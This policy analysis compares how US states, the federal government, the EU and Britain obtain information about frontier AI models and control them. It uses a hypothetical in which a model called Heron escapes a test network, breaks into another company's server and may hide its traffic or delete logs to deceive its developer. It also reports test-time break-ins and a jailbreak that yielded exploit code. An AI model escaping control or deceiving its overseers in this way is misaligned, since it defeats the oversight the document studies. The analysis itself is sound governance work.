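A state that depends on what companies choose to assess and summarise needs another source of information, and employees are the obvious one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the full statute, bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the reporting law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

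If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This strong protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who overhears that Heron's test results were falsified must rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

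The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois protects employees who raise safety concerns and provides confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. The smallest developer that California can fine has just over $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that. Fines for several violations could add up, and an official finding that a company lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine. Still, a developer that expected an incident report to delay it by a month might lose less by paying the fine.

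### Who checks the reports?

Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, the auditor will check each year whether the developer follows its safety framework. A summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

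Such an audit could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. It is less likely to help if the promised test was poor, because auditors judge the company against its own framework.

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no compute or revenue threshold, deadline for reporting incidents or whistleblower rule. It expressly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

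Under SB 813, a developer may pay its auditor at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and independence, but the bill doesn't entitle the state to the auditor's findings about any particular model.

A developer might still want an audit in case someone later sues over harm from its model, because SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

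CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed the 2025 version, under which auditors would enrol with the same agency and meet minimum standards for any audit under a state statute. SB 53 requires no audit, so for frontier developers the register is mostly preparation for an audit requirement that California has not yet created.

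### A break-in during a test

Suppose Heron's developer, a large company, runs an internal hacking test in January 2027. Heron is working as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with software tools, and its target is a dummy network. It finds a way onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and staff discover the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11. The case resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when only California's law was in force.

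California's clause on model weights doesn't apply, because nobody accessed or altered Heron's own weights. "Loss of control" describes the event well, but the clause with that name covers only events that cause death or bodily injury.

The clause on harm from a catastrophic risk is less clear. The reading that fits the text better is that no catastrophic risk has materialised until more than 50 people are dead or badly hurt, or the loss exceeds $1 billion. The clause could also be read to cover any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack, because such an attack is on the list of things a model might do in a catastrophe. But evading the developer's control is on the same list, and if any harm from that were enough, legislators would have had no reason to require an injury in the loss-of-control clause.

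The remaining question is whether Heron used deception. If it got out through an unpatched software flaw, the developer can argue that it defeated the controls without deceiving anyone. If Heron disguised its traffic as a routine update, or deleted log entries so that staff wouldn't notice, the clause may well apply. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help the developer, because a hacking test is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer. It might help if the company had been testing whether Heron would evade the company's monitors, even though the server Heron broke into was real. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

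If Heron deceived no one, the developer probably does not have to file an incident report with California. If Heron did deceive someone and the risk is serious enough, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The deadline is January 26 if the deception was plain from the start, and later if staff needed another week with the logs to find it.

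The company would have to notify New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 14. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, which leaves less room for a slow investigation. But the Act may not cover Heron. If the company trained the model in Texas, tested it in San Francisco and has never released it, the model has no obvious link to New York. It might still count as "operating" there if staff in a Manhattan office use it every day.

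Illinois would also require a report by January 14, to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General, if it defines an incident as the other two states do. Dunne's account supports the view that it does, and Wilson Sonsini finds that Illinois's core duties closely match those of the other two.

In California and New York, the 24-hour rule applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, the event must already be a critical safety incident, and a loss of control becomes one only after someone has been hurt. Suppose the server belongs to a hospital and controls equipment that patients depend on. Unless Heron also deceived its developer, the text arguably doesn't require the urgent warning before someone is hurt. A court might well read the rule more broadly.

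The state could still find out in other ways. The developer's next quarterly summary might mention the break-in, if the developer treats it as part of an assessment of risks from internal use. A covered employee could report it to the Attorney General. The server's owner could also report it, because California and New York accept incident reports from the public. But their offices are only required to review developers' reports, and the owner would first have to discover that the intruder was an AI model.

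## What does Washington see before a release, and is it voluntary?

No federal statute requires an American developer to tell the government about a frontier model before releasing it. Federal officials see unreleased models mainly because developers agree to show them. In the summer of 2026, however, the government also used export law and direct requests from the White House, and people disagree about how free the developers were to decline.

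### From a reporting duty to testing by agreement

Washington briefly had a reporting rule of its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. California and New York later adopted the same threshold. The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

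A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. President Trump canceled President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The testing programme continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had given it versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

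This is better access than any state law provides, but CAISI can't require it. A developer that holds a model unreleased for six months has no federal duty to disclose that the model exists.

### The order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before such technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials worried about models that could find long-overlooked flaws in crucial systems. They also had to accept that a private company was deciding who could repair their systems first.

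The timing supports the view that Mythos prompted the order that followed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, Anthropic says it had spent the past ten weeks working with the government as officials developed their approach, which means the work began in late April.

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. BGR calls the text he signed on June 2 a scaled-back version. Some companies had also wanted a shorter government review than officials were discussing, such as 14 days, The Portland Medium reported. The final text allows up to 30 days.

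Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending government computers, but its third section sets up a procedure for frontier models.

The procedure starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks for measuring a model's abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer could train its model on a published test, but it also means developers can't determine for themselves whether their models are covered.

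The developer therefore has to ask the government about a model still under development. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in this part of the order.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this period as the 30 days before the public release, which comes later. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, plans to release it to partners on February 1. The government could have it from January 2. The partners would then use Heron before everyone else, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage may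 last, so the whole delay could be longer than 30 days.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order also asks CISA to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Ideally, defenders would use Heron to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker could buy access to it.

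The section ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision limits only that section of the order. Under another clause, the order doesn't impair any power an agency already has by law. Under a third, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait for approval could not sue based on the no-licensing provision.

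Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates. That machinery is narrow, though, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The agencies' existing powers became important ten days later. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

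Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter on June 12 ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law can reach them because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raises the same problem for Anthropic's business customers. A company whose software passed requests to Fable 5 would have had to know the nationality of every user.

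*Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that the letter required a licence to export or transfer the two models. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement under a different law, less than two weeks after the June 2 order disclaimed licensing. The order and the requirement are legally consistent, but a developer who had read only the order would have had a poor idea of the government's power over developers.

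Anthropic says the government acted after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic reran the exploit demonstration on other models and says that all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic also says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company at first received only verbal evidence.

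The administration's public case was mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official was anonymous and Anthropic ran its own tests, so neither account is enough to establish how dangerous the bypass was.

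The suspension may have been retaliation for Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, but that is a guess, and a plausible fear of hackers would explain the same events. The clash arose because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The day after the suspension, the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a jab at Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. But LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the earlier dispute had been easing in parts of the government. The controls also ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had made a technical fix.

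The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming work more often. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the same department had treated as grounds for a suspension.

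Washington let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic published a list of commitments the same day. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside the testers. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

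Anthropic says these commitments reflect existing work as well as new proposals. They were published on the day the controls ended, so it is reasonable to infer that the commitments helped end the controls. Because Washington suspended these two models, it will probably see more of Anthropic's next ones.

The episode casts doubt on the idea that cooperation before launch is the safe course. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the release, and the testing included thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards. This did not prevent the suspension, which resulted from a later finding by another company's researchers.

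### What did the government ask of OpenAI?

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6, the next big release, to the government for about a month before its limited launch on June 26, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release, Quartz (2026) reported. About 20 companies got access at first.

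The government's request is well established because OpenAI announced it. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and that their participation "has been shared with the government". According to Quartz, Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Sharing a list of partners is different from submitting it for approval, and the evidence for approval consists of press reports, including accounts of this memo.

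Those reports are consistent with one another, and government approval also fits the other events. OpenAI said the government supported its plans for a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. A company with complete control of its launch date would be unlikely to mention such a condition.

It is much less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had said no. The company knew that Anthropic had lost its best product overnight two weeks earlier, and on June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, whose department had issued the Anthropic order. Fear of the same treatment may well have made refusing less attractive, but it can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's agreement. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic suspension. In the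 memo, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model".

OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as voluntary. No known law required anyone to approve the model, yet most of its customers waited while the government looked at it. Fable 5 did need a licence, so Lutnick's wording was accurate when he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

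Showing a model to the government can fairly be called voluntary under the law, but the word poorly describes a launch in which officials have a say in who the first customers are. Neither company refused to cooperate, so the summer's events provide no direct evidence of the consequences of refusing.

### A rulebook that outsiders can't read

Both releases came before the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, and officials went through it with companies at the White House the next day. Axios later reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even those companies are relying largely on memory.

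Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. One of them described the official position as "you know what I mean". The framework is looser than the June order, under which the NSA would compare a model's cyber skills with a set threshold. The two might be consistent if the classified benchmark supplies the missing definition.

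The government asked for models as close as possible to their public release. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers will use, which keeps the results from going out of date. But the developer has little time to fix serious problems at that stage, and its staff may already have been using the model for months.

The framework does address internal use during the review. For up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own. If she is right, Heron's developer would have to restrict its engineers' use of Heron while the government tested it, which is more than any of the three state laws requires. The developer could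 still use the model as it liked until the review began.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, though the Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were thinking of adding them. It has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

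People who otherwise disagree about AI policy have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, says a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A sponsor of one bill in Congress wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

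Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he sees none for hiding how the programme works. The administration's defenders say that secrecy protects national security and that the document is still changing. Neither seems a strong reason to withhold, for example, the list of offices that take part in a review or how a developer can dispute a decision.

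Secrecy also makes the framework less voluntary for companies that were not part of the discussions. A small developer can't sensibly decline terms it has never seen. It may also lose business if customers start to prefer models they see as government-approved, a worry that smaller and open-source laboratories raised with Nolan. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September 9 a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

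The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House doesn't appear to have published it since. The same article reported Altman saying that OpenAI had already submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

### The Accord of September 29

The government's next step was an accord that relied on AI companies to monitor themselves. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, after a summer in which several developers' models had broken into outside systems during tests. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his term for AI.

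The Accord calls for four layers of control. On December 3, officials met the signatories and announced dates for these layers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates. The descriptions in the table follow Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| Layer | What it should do | Date set on December 3 |
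|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
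| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The Accord is broader than the June order in that it applies during training and mentions models that enter other systems unexpectedly. It would therefore be relevant if Heron escaped from a test months before launch. Its external audits could also begin well before those Illinois requires from 2028.

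The audit findings go to the company's board. None of the four layers gives the government access to a model or a copy of an audit, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the companies don't have to publish the results. The audits in Illinois, by contrast, will produce a report for the state and the public. If Heron's auditor found in March 2027 that the controls had failed, the Accord would call on the developer to tell its directors and fix the problem, but not to tell the government.

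The Accord has no penalties for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

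Precedent supports the sceptics. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Models have since become much more dangerous. KIOS adds that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had promised to. The Accord's new element is its dates. After December 31, anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and any company that can't will have missed a deadline the White House announced.

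The promise to meet regularly and set common standards carries an antitrust risk, because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due around February 1, 2027, just after the Accord's second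 deadline.

The force must keep America in the lead and study the risks, and its announced tasks are to coordinate and produce a report. That description doesn't give it the right to examine a model.

Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, has stronger tools. It enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can compel companies to hand over documents. On September 30, the day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Such an investigation covers what a company has already done and told people, so it cannot replace testing a model before release. However, the FTC could use it to obtain internal test results that no developer would have volunteered.

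The FTC's powers might make the Accord partly enforceable. Suppose Heron's developer tells customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor is monitoring its models, when it has never hired one. The Accord provides no penalty for that, but the FTC could treat the false statement as deception. To do so, Ferguson would have to be willing to bring a case against one of the companies that his task force is supposed to help keep ahead.

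## What can the European Union and Britain demand to see?

The European Union can order a developer to let it inspect a frontier model, while American agencies test such models under agreements with developers. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026, when EU officials could not.

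### The AI Act's duties

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. A model qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The law covers more kinds of harm than American state laws do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as examples.

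*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Training Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the run lasts 120 days at a steady rate, Heron passes the threshold of 10²⁵ on day 10. But the developer knows from its plans that Heron will pass it, so the two weeks may start before training does. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission would learn how much computation Heron takes long before anyone knew what the model could do.

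The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission also publishes a list of the models in this class.

*Article 53* sets four duties for every general-purpose model. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
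- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act's wording, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require an outside evaluator.

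The developer of an open-weight model is exempt from the first two of the four basic duties if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. An open model with 50 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would normally qualify for the exemption. With 300 billion parameters it would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

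### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open, including how fast "without undue delay" is. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, fills them in. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers systemic-risk models, calls for developers to write a safety framework and then a model report for each model. The report describes the model and its behaviour, documents the risk assessment, tests and safeguards, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. In it, the developer must also justify the decision to go ahead and state what would make that justification fail. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 working days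 later. California, by contrast, lets developers redact their transparency reports.

The chapter's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

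California would probably get a report of Heron's January 11 break-in at another company only if the model had deceived its developer. The Code would require a report by January 16 if the break-in counted as a serious breach, even though nobody was hurt. But the European rules may not apply to Heron before its release.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, but the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

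### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.

If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other means, including access to its source code.

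In July the Commission adopted *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, under which this access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Testers with an employee's access could use a version of Heron without its safeguards. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions secret.

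Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Interim measures require both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, so the Commission might be unable to order them for a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

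Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

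The European powers therefore cover most of the steps between disclosure and prohibition. The training summary is public disclosure, the documentation and model report are confidential reporting, and Article 92 makes government testing compulsory. Article 93 goes beyond monitoring into regulation, since it includes the power to order corrections and suspend a model. The Act does not require a license, so Heron's developer could file its model report and launch on March 1 without waiting for approval.

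How much the Commission can do with these powers depends on its staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29 and divides them into two sets. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Arab48 instead says that the 30 or so replies concerned safety and security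 measures, and that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests.

The document was titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request, though they can be liable for a misleading reply. But under Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, the developer "shall supply the information requested", so the recipients would have been unwise to treat the request as optional.

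In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' attacks on outside systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' earlier reports had evidently been incomplete, since officials still had to ask for the number of incidents.

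Three civil society groups, backed by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. Their open letter says the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to do much of this, but by late November its only known actions were requests for information.

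### Britain tests by agreement

AISI has no legal right to enter a company or demand a model. It tests what developers choose to give it, and this has sometimes worked better than having a law. In May 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers applied, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and that Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about Mythos without agreeing to any access. AISI was the only European body to have tested Mythos directly.

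A developer has reasons to prefer AISI, since the institute can find faults that the company missed and can't fine anyone for them. But access by agreement can end without warning, and the developer's consent isn't always enough. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October 12 AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain itself had no legal means of ending the interruption.

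Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, promised new protections in a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He told developers, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No British law lets him stop a release on those grounds, so he could only appeal to them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty for AI developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services.

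According to Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government went further within days and proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This could give Britain a power similar to the Commission's under Article 92. The bill had reached the House of Lords by October, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted access to models as a gap on November 18.

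A separate frontier AI bill is only a proposal. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Keeping the two bodies separate would let AISI go on advising developers while the regulator handled penalties. Developers might still be more guarded with AISI if they expected its findings to reach the regulator.

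### One unreleased model, three officials

Suppose it is mid-January 2027. Heron's developer, an American company, is using the model internally and plans to launch it in the United States and Europe on March 1. The table shows what an official in each place could obtain.

| | European official | British official | American official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Notice within two weeks | Only what the developer offers | No federal right to it |
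| Test results | Documents on request; full model report around launch under the Code | By agreement | By agreement; California receives summaries of internal-use risks |
| Direct access to the model | By order, with fines for refusal | By agreement, if Washington doesn't block it | By agreement, with reduced safeguards in some cases |
| Report of an escape during a test | Within two to fifteen days under the Code, if serious | By agreement | State reports in some cases; no federal duty |
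| Power to stop the launch | Interim order if the developer appears to have broken the Act | None | Export controls, which stopped Fable 5 after its release |

The European column looks the strongest, but a lawyer for the developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover Heron in January. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't say so.

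The Commission could reasonably answer that three of the Act's provisions would make little sense if it applied to models only after launch. The two-week notice can fall due while a model is still in training, Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and an interim order can keep a model from reaching the market. This argument is fairly good for a model that a developer is preparing to sell in Europe.

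The European Commission may also be able to argue that the AI Act already applies if the developer only uses Heron internally. A model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover systemic-risk models, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission could make this argument if engineers in a Dublin office relied on Heron every day, but the argument would be much weaker if only staff in San Francisco used it.

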